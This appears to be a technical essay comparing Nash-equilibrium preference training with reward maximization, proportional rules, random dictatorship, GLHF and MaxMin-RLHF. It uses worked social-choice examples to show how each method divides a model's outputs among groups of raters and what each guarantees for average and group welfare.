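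Changing the objective doesn't remove the bias, because Nash training and reward maximization learn from the same comparisons. Suppose that raters have no real preference between spring and autumn in Rome, but the reference model says "spring" 90% of the time, and familiarity affects raters' choices as follows:

log-odds of preferring y to y′ = α · log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)).

If α is 0.5, the odds in favour of "spring" are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so 75% of raters choose it. A model trained with the Nash method then answers "spring" every time without a penalty, and 99% of the time with a penalty of 0.1. The penalty also favours "spring" here, because the reference model prefers the same familiar answer as the raters.

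The same happens with any number of equally good responses. If α is above zero and one response is more familiar than the rest, a majority prefers it to each of the others, so it is a Condorcet winner. Even a very small bias has this effect if the panel is large enough to detect it.

Familiarity can also break a cycle that comes from real differences in taste. Among the dinner raters, 60% prefer the curry to the risotto, but only 35% prefer it to the pizza. If the curry recipe gains 16 percentage points in both comparisons because its text seems more familiar, it beats the risotto by 76% to 24% and the pizza by 51% to 49%. The curry is then the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium changes from a mixture of the three dishes to always choosing curry.

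A liking for familiar text is arguably a real preference that a model should satisfy, in which case Nash training is working as intended when it collapses. The bias could also increase diversity, by turning a Condorcet winner that reads unusually into one member of a cycle. But when responses are about equally good, which is when variety harms users least, the bias favours a single answer under either method.

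### What a fair test would need

A fair test would train the same starting model with Nash training, PPO and DPO on the same preference data, and would measure the starting model's diversity too. It should run each method at several penalty strengths, since equal coefficients don't mean equal pressure to stay near the reference. Researchers could then compare the models' diversity at the same win rate against a fixed opponent. Matching win rates matters because a model can keep its variety without improving much. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept nearly all the original model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the original's only about half the time.

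Matching models by their KL distance from the reference can show which responses each method favours, while matching by win rate shows how much variety each method loses at the same quality. If the reference model gives every response equally often, the KL distance equals the logarithm of the number of responses minus the policy's entropy, so two policies at the same distance have the same entropy. On the dinner prompt, reward maximization with a penalty of about 0.4 is as far from the reference as the 50-30-20 equilibrium, but it gives 51% risotto, 26% curry and 23% pizza. The two policies are equally diverse but favour different dishes.

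Sixteen samples per prompt are too few to measure a mixture. A response with 5% probability is missing from 44% of such sets, and the margin of error for a response with 50% probability is about 25 percentage points. With 400 samples, that margin falls to five points. The samples should come from the model's unmodified probabilities, because a lower temperature changes the mixture.

Diversity measures need to count rewordings of the same answer as one answer. For prompts like the dinner question, researchers could sort the responses by dish. For longer text, they could group responses by the position taken or the solution used, have people check the groups, and leave out responses that are simply wrong.

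They would also need to compare the groups with what the raters want. The ratio that Skobelev and colleagues use detects too much or too little variety, but it can miss a mismatch between how often a model gives each answer and how many raters prefer it. The dinner raters' favourites split 35% curry, 40% risotto and 25% pizza. A model that suggests curry 25% of the time, risotto 35% and pizza 40% has a ratio of exactly 1, even though it most often suggests pizza, the favourite of the fewest raters.

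The prompts matter most, because theory predicts different results for different kinds of prompts. To sort prompts by kind, researchers would need many raters to compare every pair of answers to each prompt.

| Raters' preferences | Prediction for a weak penalty |
|---|---|
| Two answers, with a clear majority for one | Both methods collapse to the majority's answer |
| Several answers, one of them a Condorcet winner | Nash training collapses to that answer, and reward maximization to the one with the highest score |
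| Several answers in an uneven cycle | Nash training gives the proportions that the margins imply, and reward maximization collapses |

If Nash training produced more varied answers only for the third kind of prompt, and in roughly the predicted proportions, the game would be the likely cause. If answers became more varied for all three kinds, a stronger effective penalty or unfinished training would be a better explanation. Developers could then get the same variety from reward maximization by strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

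## How much of the output a minority gets

Even if a fair test showed that Nash training produces the mixtures the theory predicts, a minority could still see very little of the answer it prefers, because the equilibrium sets each answer's share without regard to how many raters rank it first. A case with three groups of raters shows how much an answer's share of the output can differ from the share of raters who rank it first.

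### Three groups and a formula

Suppose a share a of raters rank three answers y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, a share b rank them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a share c rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Only the second group prefers y₂ to y₁, so y₁ beats y₂ with 1 − b of the votes. Similarly, y₂ beats y₃ with 1 − c, and y₃ beats y₁ with 1 − a.

If every group is smaller than one half, these majorities form a cycle. Each answer's weight is the margin between the other two, and the three margins add up to one half, so the equilibrium policy is

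π* = (1 − 2c, 1 − 2a, 1 − 2b).

| Raters who rank y₁ / y₂ / y₃ first | Share of output for y₁ / y₂ / y₃ |
|---|---|
| 35 / 40 / 25% (the dinner raters) | 50 / 30 / 20% |
| 40 / 35 / 25% | 50 / 20 / 30% |
| 49 / 49 / 2% | 96 / 2 / 2% |
| 49 / 26 / 25% | 50 / 2 / 48% |
| 51 / 24 / 25% | 100 / 0 / 0% |

The two columns agree for every group only when the three groups are equal.

The share of y₁ depends only on c, the size of the group that ranks it second. Between the first row and the second, 5% of raters move from the risotto group to the curry group. The curry stays at 50%, while the pizza gains ten points although its group has not grown. If 5% of raters moved from the pizza group to the risotto group instead, they would move the risotto from last place to first and the curry from second place to last. The risotto would still get 30%, and the curry would rise from 50% to 60%.

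In the third row, the 49% of raters who rank y₂ first see it 2% of the time and get y₁, their last choice, 96% of the time. The policy includes y₂ only to counter y₃, and it needs very little y₂ because y₃ beats y₁ by just 51 to 49. With the same raters, reward maximization would always give y₂, which has the highest average win rate (73.5%), and the other group of 49% would never see its favourite.

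Once a group makes up more than half of the raters, its first choice beats everything else and gets all the output. In the last two rows, the largest group grows from 49% to 51%, and the favourite of a quarter of the raters drops from 48% of the output to zero.

### Two meanings of "preserve"

Liu and colleagues say that mixed equilibria preserve minority preferences, by which they mean that the model does not collapse to a single response. The 96-2-2 policy meets that standard. They are more cautious in their discussion section than in their abstract, conceding that equilibria "may overlook certain preferences" and calling for better methods. They cite the four-response table in which the equilibrium policy never outputs one member of the Smith set.

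Xiao and colleagues use a stronger standard that requires the proportions to be right. They imagine a restaurant chain that asks a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90-10 or 20-80, so a model that merely mentions both dishes doesn't help. If the customers split 49-49-2 over three dishes, a model that played the equilibrium would badly misrepresent demand.

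Mixed equilibria fail the stronger standard, and they would also fail a much weaker version that only required each group's favourite to get some fixed fraction of its proportional share, such as a tenth, however small that fraction was. The share of y₂ is 1 − 2a, which shrinks to zero as the first group approaches one half, even if nearly half of the raters rank y₂ first.

### Estimating group sizes from comparisons

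Kim and colleagues propose a rule that aims at proportional shares directly. Developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, which don't reveal how many raters rank each response first. They do set an upper limit, however. Raters who rank a response first prefer it in every comparison, so their number can't exceed its share of the votes in its worst comparison:

u(y) = the lowest value of P(y ≻ y′) over all rivals y′.

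The rule gives each response a probability proportional to this limit, π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y′).

For the dinner raters, the curry's lowest win rate is 35% (against the pizza), the risotto's is 40% (against the curry) and the pizza's is 25% (against the risotto). The share of raters who like a dish best can't exceed its lowest win rate. Both sets of numbers add up to 100%, so each share must equal the dish's lowest win rate. The rule therefore gives each dish exactly the share of raters who like it best, using the same table that gives 50-30-20 under Nash training. It also gives the right split on the Rome question, with 51% "spring" and 49% "autumn".

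The limits usually add up to more than 100%, and the match is only approximate, as with Brandl and Brandt's 900 voters.

| Option | Voters who rank it first | Upper limit | Proportional rule | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0% |

The limits add up to 125%, so each group gets at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of its proportional share. Option 4 reappears, but a fifth of the output goes to option 2, which no voter ranks first. A developer can calculate the 80% guarantee from the comparisons alone, without knowing the groups.

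### What the rule guarantees

Kim and colleagues judge rules by four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if some raters move a response up in their rankings, its probability does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one is at least as probable.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response gets at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who rank it first.
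- Population-bounded manipulability: the most output a group can win for its favourite by misreporting is limited by the group's size.

Their rule satisfies all four. Reward maximization satisfies the first two, and Nash training satisfies only Pareto efficiency. Nash training can violate monotonicity when preferences form a cycle. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, each response gets a third of the output. If another 10% of raters come to prefer B to C, B's share falls to a quarter, while A's rises to a half.

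They prove that under the proportional rule, a group with a share w of the raters can't push its favourite above (1 + w)/2 of the output by lying about its preferences. This limit is loose, since it allows a third of the raters to take two thirds of the output. The gain is much smaller in their example, where a group lies about two responses it doesn't care about. With nearly equal groups (δ = 0.01), the lie raises the group's favourite from 33% to 37% under the proportional rule, compared with 0% to 94% under Nash training.

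The proportionality guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. If raters split 50-50 on every pair among M responses, the data don't distinguish the responses, so a rule can do no better than give each a probability of 1/M. The same data could come from a population in which half the raters rank y₁ first and the other half rank it last. The raters who rank it first would then see it 1/M of the time, when a proportional share would be half. No method that uses only pairwise data can therefore guarantee every population more than 2/M of a proportional share, which is 2% for 100 responses and practically nothing for free text.

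Paraphrases cause a more immediate problem. Suppose the dinner model has two wordings of the curry recipe that raters like equally. Each has a limit of 35%, because each still loses to the pizza by 65 to 35. Together they get 70/135, or 52% of the output, up from 35% with one wording. With ten wordings, the curry gets 84%. The equilibrium policy keeps the curry at 50% however many wordings there are, so Nash training is clearly better on this point. A developer who wanted proportional shares would have to group responses by meaning before applying the rule.

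### Trading proportionality for the majority's choice

A rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner can't guarantee every group some output, since it leaves nothing for the 49% on the Rome question. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise:

π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(k · u(y)).

This section uses k for the constant that the paper calls β, to avoid confusion with the KL penalty. Setting k = 0 gives the proportional rule. As k grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit. Only a Condorcet winner can have a limit above one half, so if there is one, the policy approaches it. For the dinner raters, k = 10 gives about 32% curry, 60% risotto and 8% pizza, and a very large k gives risotto every time.

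The required k depends on the size of the majority. On the Rome question, k must be about 108 to give "spring" 90% of the output. On the sunscreen question, where 99% of raters prefer "yes", the rule gives "yes" 99% of the output even at k = 0.

### Testing the proportional rule

Kim and colleagues score a policy by its worst-served group. They divide each response's share of the output by the share of raters who rank it first, and take the lowest result. A policy scores 1 if the two shares match for every response, and 0 if it never produces one group's favourite response.

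Their only comparison with Nash training uses 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and they trained no language model for it. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash training | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, k = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, very large k | 77.8% | 0 |

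Nash training and reward maximization both scored zero for proportionality. Reward maximization had a slightly higher win rate because it picks the film with the best average record, and the win rate was measured against an opponent choosing films at random. Nash training was less open to manipulation. A group that misreported its preferences gained an average of 6.1 percentage points for its favourite under reward maximization, 1.2 under Nash training and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with k = 1.

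They also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated raters ranked ten colours. In the second, 80% of the raters wanted answers written for a child and 20% wanted answers only a PhD student could follow. In the third, 80% wanted a friendly tone and 20% wanted an unfriendly one. They used DPO as the comparison here because the version of Nash training they considered can't learn from a fixed dataset. Each cell gives the win rate against the original model, then the proportionality score.

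| Task | Proportional rule, k = 0 | Proportional rule, k = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6%, 0.088 | 84.3%, 0.000 | 85.7%, 0.000 |
| Level of expertise | 76.1%, 0.143 | 76.4%, 0.127 | 77.0%, 0.132 |
| Tone | 84.0%, 0.501 | 85.3%, 0.364 | 84.8%, 0.379 |

These results are much weaker than the theory predicts. With only two kinds of answer, the rule should match the groups perfectly and score 1. If the 20% group was underrepresented, as the high win rates suggest, a score of 0.143 means that PhD-level answers made up about 3% of the output, and DPO scored almost as high. Kim and colleagues blame noise from GPT-4.1, which they used to sort the answers into groups, and call their findings initial evidence. The rule is also harder to apply to text than to films. A developer can't compare a response with every possible rival, so they train the model to find the rival that beats each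 response most often, and errors in that step carry over to the policy.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, which returns a randomly chosen rater's favourite, would give each group a share of the output equal to its share of the raters. It satisfies all four axioms, and no rater can gain by lying, because a rater's ballot matters only when it is the one drawn. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that, by classical theorems, random dictatorship is the only rule with this protection when people may have any preferences over the outcomes.

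Developers can't implement random dictatorship with pairwise data, so they would have to ask raters for their favourite answers. Nobody can rank every possible answer to a prompt, but people can write the answer they would like to see, and a model that imitates a random sample of these answers comes close to random dictatorship. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusually representative group of writers. It may explain why Skobelev and colleagues could make a model's answers nearly as varied as a population's by fine-tuning it on people's own survey answers.

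Random dictatorship gives everyone equal weight, regardless of how much they care. *Algorithmic Impact* points out that it will mostly carry out a majority's preference even when that preference is weak and does outsized harm to a minority. Random dictatorship also takes no account of second choices. In the worst cases that *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) constructs, its shortfall in average welfare grows in proportion to the number of options.

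### What one draw gives one person

These shares describe thousands of conversations, but most people ask a question once, so for them the policy is a lottery. Political philosophers have studied whether lotteries treat people fairly in elections and in the distribution of scarce goods.

Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed a thought experiment in which each district draws one ballot at random and elects the candidate named on it. A candidate with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. The appeal is that many draws average out, so a party with 20% support in every district would win around 20% of the seats. But Amar thought the method would work only for choosing representatives, who then decide policy together, and not for deciding issues directly. A chatbot's answers also average out over many conversations, but they aren't combined into a joint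 decision, so a user who prefers pizza but gets a curry recipe is not represented by the pizza recipe another user gets.

*Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) defends the same lottery for single decisions. Saunders argues that the lottery gives every voter an equal chance of casting the deciding vote, and that majority rule can be unjust when it permanently excludes the same minority. This argument applies well to a chatbot that people use every day. If a user sides with a 40% minority on each of a hundred two-answer questions, Nash training without a penalty never gives them the answer they prefer, while random dictatorship gives it to them about 40 times.

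The argument does not extend to equilibrium mixtures, though. Saunders's lottery is fair because each person has an equal chance of deciding, which makes each option's chance proportional to its support. An equilibrium that gives one group of 49% its favourite 96% of the time and another group of 49% its favourite 2% of the time does not give people equal chances. People who defend Nash training because it "gives everyone a chance" are giving a reason to use random dictatorship instead.

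Even proportional chances are controversial. The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that a weighted lottery can substitute for this when a good can't be divided. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. When rescuers can save only one of two groups, the usual proposals are to save the larger group, give both groups equal chances, or weight the chances by group size (Saunders 2009, *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*). On the Rome question, these correspond to always answering "spring", flipping a fair coin, and answering "spring" 51% of the time. Saunders defends the weighted lottery but says it has perhaps had the least support of the three.

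An outcome can also be fair in Broome's sense without satisfying anyone. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. A model that suggested plain rice to everybody would meet this standard.

The draw is also hard to trust. In *The equality of lotteries* (2008), Saunders argues that an equal chance can stand in for an equal claim, and that people may have reason to prefer a purpose-built lottery to a "natural" one that they suspect of bias. A language model's sampler draws its random numbers fairly, but the odds come from the training data, the reference model and the penalty. Users can't check the odds and usually don't know that there was a draw.

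Sampling also makes answers inconsistent. Someone who asks the 50-30-20 policy for a dinner idea twice will get two different dishes 62% of the time. That is harmless for recipes, but not for advice that people need to act on together. Sampling can also produce an answer that most people reject. Random dictatorship would give the 900 voters option 4 a quarter of the time, although three quarters of them rank it last. Nash training has the advantage of never giving option 4, but in a cycle, every answer it gives has an alternative that a majority prefers. For example, 75% of raters would swap the pizza recipe for risotto.

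### Alternatives to randomizing

Lotteries make most sense when a group must share one outcome or when there isn't enough of something for everyone. Chatbot answers seldom meet either condition, because a chatbot can suggest curry to one user and pizza to another, or mention both in a single answer.

Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models serve people with different values, distinguishes three goals. Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views in the response, steerable pluralism means adapting to a particular user or group, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer about as often as a population would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) credits these definitions to Sorensen and colleagues. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) writes the distributional goal as P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y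 | x). Random dictatorship meets this last goal, but a Nash equilibrium generally doesn't.

An answer that covers several views gives every user something from a single draw. If the dinner game had a fourth response, a short list of all three dishes, and a majority preferred it to each single recipe, the list would be the Condorcet winner and Nash training would produce it every time. The policy would collapse to a pure strategy, but pizza lovers would always see a pizza, which is better for them than a 20% chance. If most raters preferred one complete recipe to a list, training would remove the list instead. Lists also take longer to read, and they don't work when the model has to commit to one thing, such as booking a table.

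A model that knows enough about each user can avoid the conflict by adapting to them. If it knew each dinner rater's taste, it could give everyone their favourite, and its overall output would still be 35% curry, 40% risotto and 25% pizza. Random dictatorship has the same overall proportions, but gives a rater their own favourite only about 35% of the time. The model could often learn a user's taste by asking. Developers can also train personalized reward models, or use methods such as group preference optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a few examples of its preferences.

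*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may guess what a user wants from stereotypes about their demographic group instead of from preferences that anyone has observed. It also warns that a model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting particular groups, and argues that any claim of pluralism must state whose preferences define success. Claims about Nash training rarely include this, so the population is by default whichever raters produced the comparisons.

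Choosing at random is still useful when the model knows nothing about the user, can give only one answer and has several good ones to choose from, as with story ideas or names for a cat. Even then, the reasons for randomizing favor proportional or equal odds over the odds that the margins happen to produce.

### Taste, fact and safety

Liu and colleagues worry about collapse mainly for prompts that ask for opinions rather than objective facts. The distinction matters because giving each group a share of the output proportional to its size is attractive only when no group's answer is wrong.

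If a model answers a factual question in proportion to what people believe, it repeats each misconception as often as people believe it. Saunders's 2010 article mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right about a matter of fact than any single person. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a randomly chosen rater is right 60% of the time and the majority about 98% of the time, so here we want the model to collapse to the majority answer. But if a common myth lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Developers therefore need evidence for factual questions rather than a better way to count votes.

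Uncertainty about a fact is not a reason to randomize either. If there is a 70% chance of rain, a model should tell every user that the chance is 70%. If it instead told 70% of users that it will rain and 30% that it won't, no user would learn the actual odds.

Safety questions are the worst fit for proportional shares. Suppose 1% of raters prefer an answer that tells people to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. Random dictatorship would give that answer in 10,000 of a million conversations, and the safe answers in the other 990,000 would not protect the people who received it. The proportional rule has the same flaw, because it gives a response zero probability only if every rater prefers the same alternative to it. Nash training would normally exclude the dangerous answer, since a majority prefers the safe one, but it would also exclude the safe answer if most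 raters were mistaken about the danger.

Saunders allows that a lottery may have to exclude some options because they are unjust, not because few people support them. A developer can do the same by ruling out dangerous answers before dividing the output among the rest. That step needs a standard of harm that does not depend on how many raters like the answer.

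## How well a lottery serves users on average and group by group

Shares of output measure how often each group gets its favourite answer, but not how much that answer matters to its members. Suppose users ask a chatbot how to walk to a museum, and it can describe either a step-free route or a slightly shorter one with stairs. For the 15% of users who can't climb stairs, the step-free route is worth 1 and the stairs are worth 0. Everyone else values the stairs at 1 and the step-free route at 0.9. Although 85% of users prefer the stairs, the step-free route is worth more on average (0.915 against 0.85).

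In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much average utility a training method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. By their measure, Nash training has the best possible worst case. That guarantee applies to average utility and does not protect any particular group.

### What comparisons reveal about intensity

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y′ with probability

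σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to each user separately, whereas standard RLHF fits one such model to all users. β measures how reliably users choose the response they value more. In this section, it never means the KL penalty coefficient. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a user who picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, for whom β = log 99, or about 4.6.

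Because choices are noisy, they carry some information about how strongly users prefer an option. At β = 4.6, users who can't climb stairs choose the step-free route 99% of the time, while the others choose the stairs only 61% of the time. Overall, the stairs win just 52% of comparisons. The step-free route is better on average once more than 9% of users need it, but it wins most comparisons only once more than 19% do. Between those two figures, the majority's mild preference for the stairs prevails even though the minority has much more at stake.

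No method can correct this from the vote alone, because a population for which the stairs are the right choice could produce the same data. For example, if every user valued the stairs 0.02 more than the step-free route, the stairs would also win 52% of comparisons.

Asking each user a second question could distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. Suppose the chatbot asks about a similar route to another museum, and users choose independently each time. About 59% of users in the divided population would choose the same kind of route twice, compared with 50% in the uniform population. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of rater types. They add that the time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

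### The best possible worst case

The distortion of a training method is

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

in the worst population for that method, given unlimited comparisons. If a KL limit applies, the numerator covers only policies within the same limit.

Without a KL penalty, both Nash training and reward maximization always choose the stairs, so the ratio for the museum prompt is 0.915/0.85, or 1.08. The ratio depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If users who can climb stairs valued the routes at 0.1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0.9, the comparisons and the loss of 0.065 would stay the same, but the ratio would be 1.76. The worst cases are therefore populations in which most users get almost nothing from any response.

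Gölz and colleagues construct such a population. One special response is worth 1 to a small minority and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other responses is worth a tiny amount to the majority and nothing to the minority. They balance the group sizes so that every comparison splits 50-50.

The curve σ is steepest at zero, so mild preferences add more votes per unit of utility than strong ones. At β = 4.6, a very mild preference moves a user's choice probability away from one half by about 1.15 times the difference in utility, while a difference of 1 moves it by only 0.49. The special response can therefore be worth 2.34 times (1.15/0.49) as much on average as any other and still only tie with the others in votes. The data are then coin flips, so when there are many responses, a method has almost no chance of finding the special one.

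For general β, this ratio is

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies one comparison. With more comparisons per user, the bound still holds for any method that gives a response losing to all the others no more than an equal share of the output. Nash training and reward maximization both meet this condition.

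Nash training matches the bound exactly. Reward maximization and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. The table gives the values that Gölz and colleagues' formulas imply without a KL limit. The figures for reward maximization assume that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently.

| β | Chance of choosing a worthless answer over a perfect one | Distortion of Nash training | Distortion of reward maximization |
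|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |

For large β, the distortion of reward maximization is at least about β and at most on the order of β². If users are nearly indifferent or choose almost at random, the two methods have nearly the same guarantee.

### Why the equilibrium does better

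The proof for Nash training is short. For a single user, the chance of preferring x to y exceeds one half by at most

(β/4) · u(x) − (σ(β) − ½) · u(y).

At β = 4.6, this equals 1.15 · u(x) − 0.49 · u(y). Because the expression is linear in the utilities, it also holds for average utilities across all users and for policies that mix responses.

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, and one of those rivals is the policy with the highest average utility. Training doesn't need to know which one it is. Putting that rival in place of y gives

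0 ≤ 1.15 · (average utility of the equilibrium) − 0.49 · (highest average utility),

so the equilibrium achieves at least 0.49/1.15, or 43%, of the highest average utility.

Reward maximization does not allow such a direct comparison. The response it chooses has the highest average win rate against the responses in the data, but it may lose to the best response. The proof must therefore compare the chosen response with the data, and then the data with the best response. Each comparison introduces a factor of 2.34, and multiplying the two gives the upper limit of 5.5.

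When there is a Condorcet winner, the guarantee doesn't require randomness, and the advantage comes entirely from testing the policy against the strongest rival. Randomizing matters when there isn't one. For the dinner prompt, a model that always suggests risotto loses to curry by 60 to 40. The left side of the inequality becomes −0.1 instead of 0, and the guarantee falls to 43% of the highest average utility minus 0.087. With the 50-30-20 mixture, the 0.087 isn't subtracted.

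*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* shows that any rule that always picks a single response, using only the table of majorities to finite precision, has a worst-case distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. Randomizing therefore accounts for at least the drop from 5β/8 to β/2. The paper also derives identical bounds for Borda and for the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. Copeland picks the same response as Nash training whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so it can do worse only when there isn't one.

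### When a KL limit makes reward maximization fail

A KL limit can make the gap much larger. Suppose the dinner model can answer with a full recipe, a bare list of ingredients or a limerick about curry. For 96% of users, the recipe is worth 1, the list 0.2 and the limerick 0. The other 4% value only the limerick, at 1. A stronger model wrote most of the responses that raters compared, so 98% of them are full recipes, 1% are ingredient lists and 1% are limericks.

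At β = 4.6, the limerick beats the recipe 4.9% of the time and the ingredients beat it 4.4% of the time. Nearly all the data are comparisons with the recipe, so the reward model scores the limerick above the ingredients. The model being trained almost never produces full recipes, and the KL limit stops it from learning to, so training can only shift it between the limerick and the ingredients. Reward maximization favours the limerick, even though the limerick is worth 0.04 on average and the ingredients are worth 0.19. Nash training favours the ingredients because 69% of raters prefer them to the limerick in a direct comparison.

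Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that the distortion of reward maximization can grow exponentially with β. Even at a fixed β, the distortion can be unbounded if a response's chance of being compared depends on what it is paired with. In both situations, Nash training guarantees a distortion of at most about β/2, for any reference model and any KL limit. The same guarantee holds for training with a KL penalty when the trained policy is compared with the best policy at the same KL distance or less.

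The exponential result requires a mismatch between the distribution of the compared responses and that of the reference model's responses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show that if developers limit extreme rewards and draw the compared responses from the reference model, the distortion of reward maximization is at most a constant times β, the same order as for Nash training. With a mismatch, the distortion in a representative regime grows roughly in proportion to β times the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions, so the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Reward maximization is therefore much safer for developers who collect fresh comparisons of their own model's responses than for those who reuse another model's data.

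### A guarantee for each group

A policy with high average utility can still fail some users completely. In the museum example, Nash training achieves 93% of the highest average utility, but users who can't climb stairs get nothing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the welfare guarantee for plain Nash training does not extend to subgroups, because the method optimizes one policy for the whole population.

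Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), gives different users different mixtures. Developers list the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. Developers could solve a separate game for each group if the groups didn't overlap, but a user in three groups still gets only one answer. Solving a separate game for every combination of groups could require up to 2^K games for K groups.

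GLHF instead keeps one candidate policy and one weight for each group. A user's answer comes from a weighted average of the policies for their groups. After the user makes a comparison, the algorithm updates the policies and weights for all those groups. The final policy is an average over all the training rounds.

With enough data, no fixed policy within the KL limit beats GLHF by more than a small margin among the members of any listed group. The proof for plain Nash training then applies to each group separately, so at β = 4.6 every group gets at least 43% of the average utility that its best fixed policy would provide. That share rises towards 100% if the group's members have the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time. GLHF would then learn to give each kind of museum visitor their preferred route.

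This need not lower the population's average, because developers can list "everyone" as one of the groups, which preserves the guarantee for the whole population. On the museum prompt, GLHF even exceeds the best fixed policy, raising average utility from 0.915 to 1. But if group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than under plain Nash training.

The group-by-group guarantee requires giving the model each user's group memberships during training and use, so someone who can't climb stairs has to disclose that. It also requires comparison data. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Suppose there are four responses, six groups and a KL limit of 0.5, and the smallest group makes up 15% of users. By the paper's formula, it takes about 1.3 million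 comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed policy wins more than 55% of the time within any group.

The method did well with far less data in two small studies. In one, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the other, a language model played different personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as under its own best fixed policy.

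| Policy | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash training | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal odds for every response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash training served the worst-off group less well than choosing a coffee at random. It raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several subgroups. This is direct evidence against the idea that a Nash policy protects minorities, although Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average. The KL limit also kept the ratios small, because no policy could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time.

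Neither study trained a language model, which would raise the same difficulty as other methods that rely on an average policy.

### Protecting the worst-off group directly

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains one policy, with a KL penalty, to maximize the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. The museum prompt shows how the targets differ when there is unlimited data and no penalty.

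| Policy | How often it gives the step-free route | Utility for users who can't climb stairs | Utility for everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash training or reward maximization | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Highest average among fixed policies | 100% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.915 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GLHF with both groups listed | Only to those who need it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MaxMin-RLHF produces a mixture here, even though there is no preference cycle, because mixing equalizes the two groups' utility. The size of the minority doesn't affect the mixture. If only 1% of users couldn't climb stairs, the policy would still describe the step-free route 91% of the time, and average utility would be 0.91, compared with 0.99 for always describing the stairs.

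Unlike GLHF, the trained model can be used without identifying a user's group, but training does require group information. If developers don't have it, MaxMin-RLHF assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. Developers must know which rater made each comparison, have several comparisons from each rater, and choose the number of groups in advance. In the experiments, the algorithm sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had already given it the correct number of groups, two.

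Comparing rewards across groups is harder to justify. Preference comparisons determine a group's Bradley-Terry scores only up to an added constant, so adding 1 to all of one group's scores changes nobody's preferences but can change which group counts as worst off. MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs some convention for putting the groups on a common scale. GLHF avoids this problem during training because it uses only preference comparisons.

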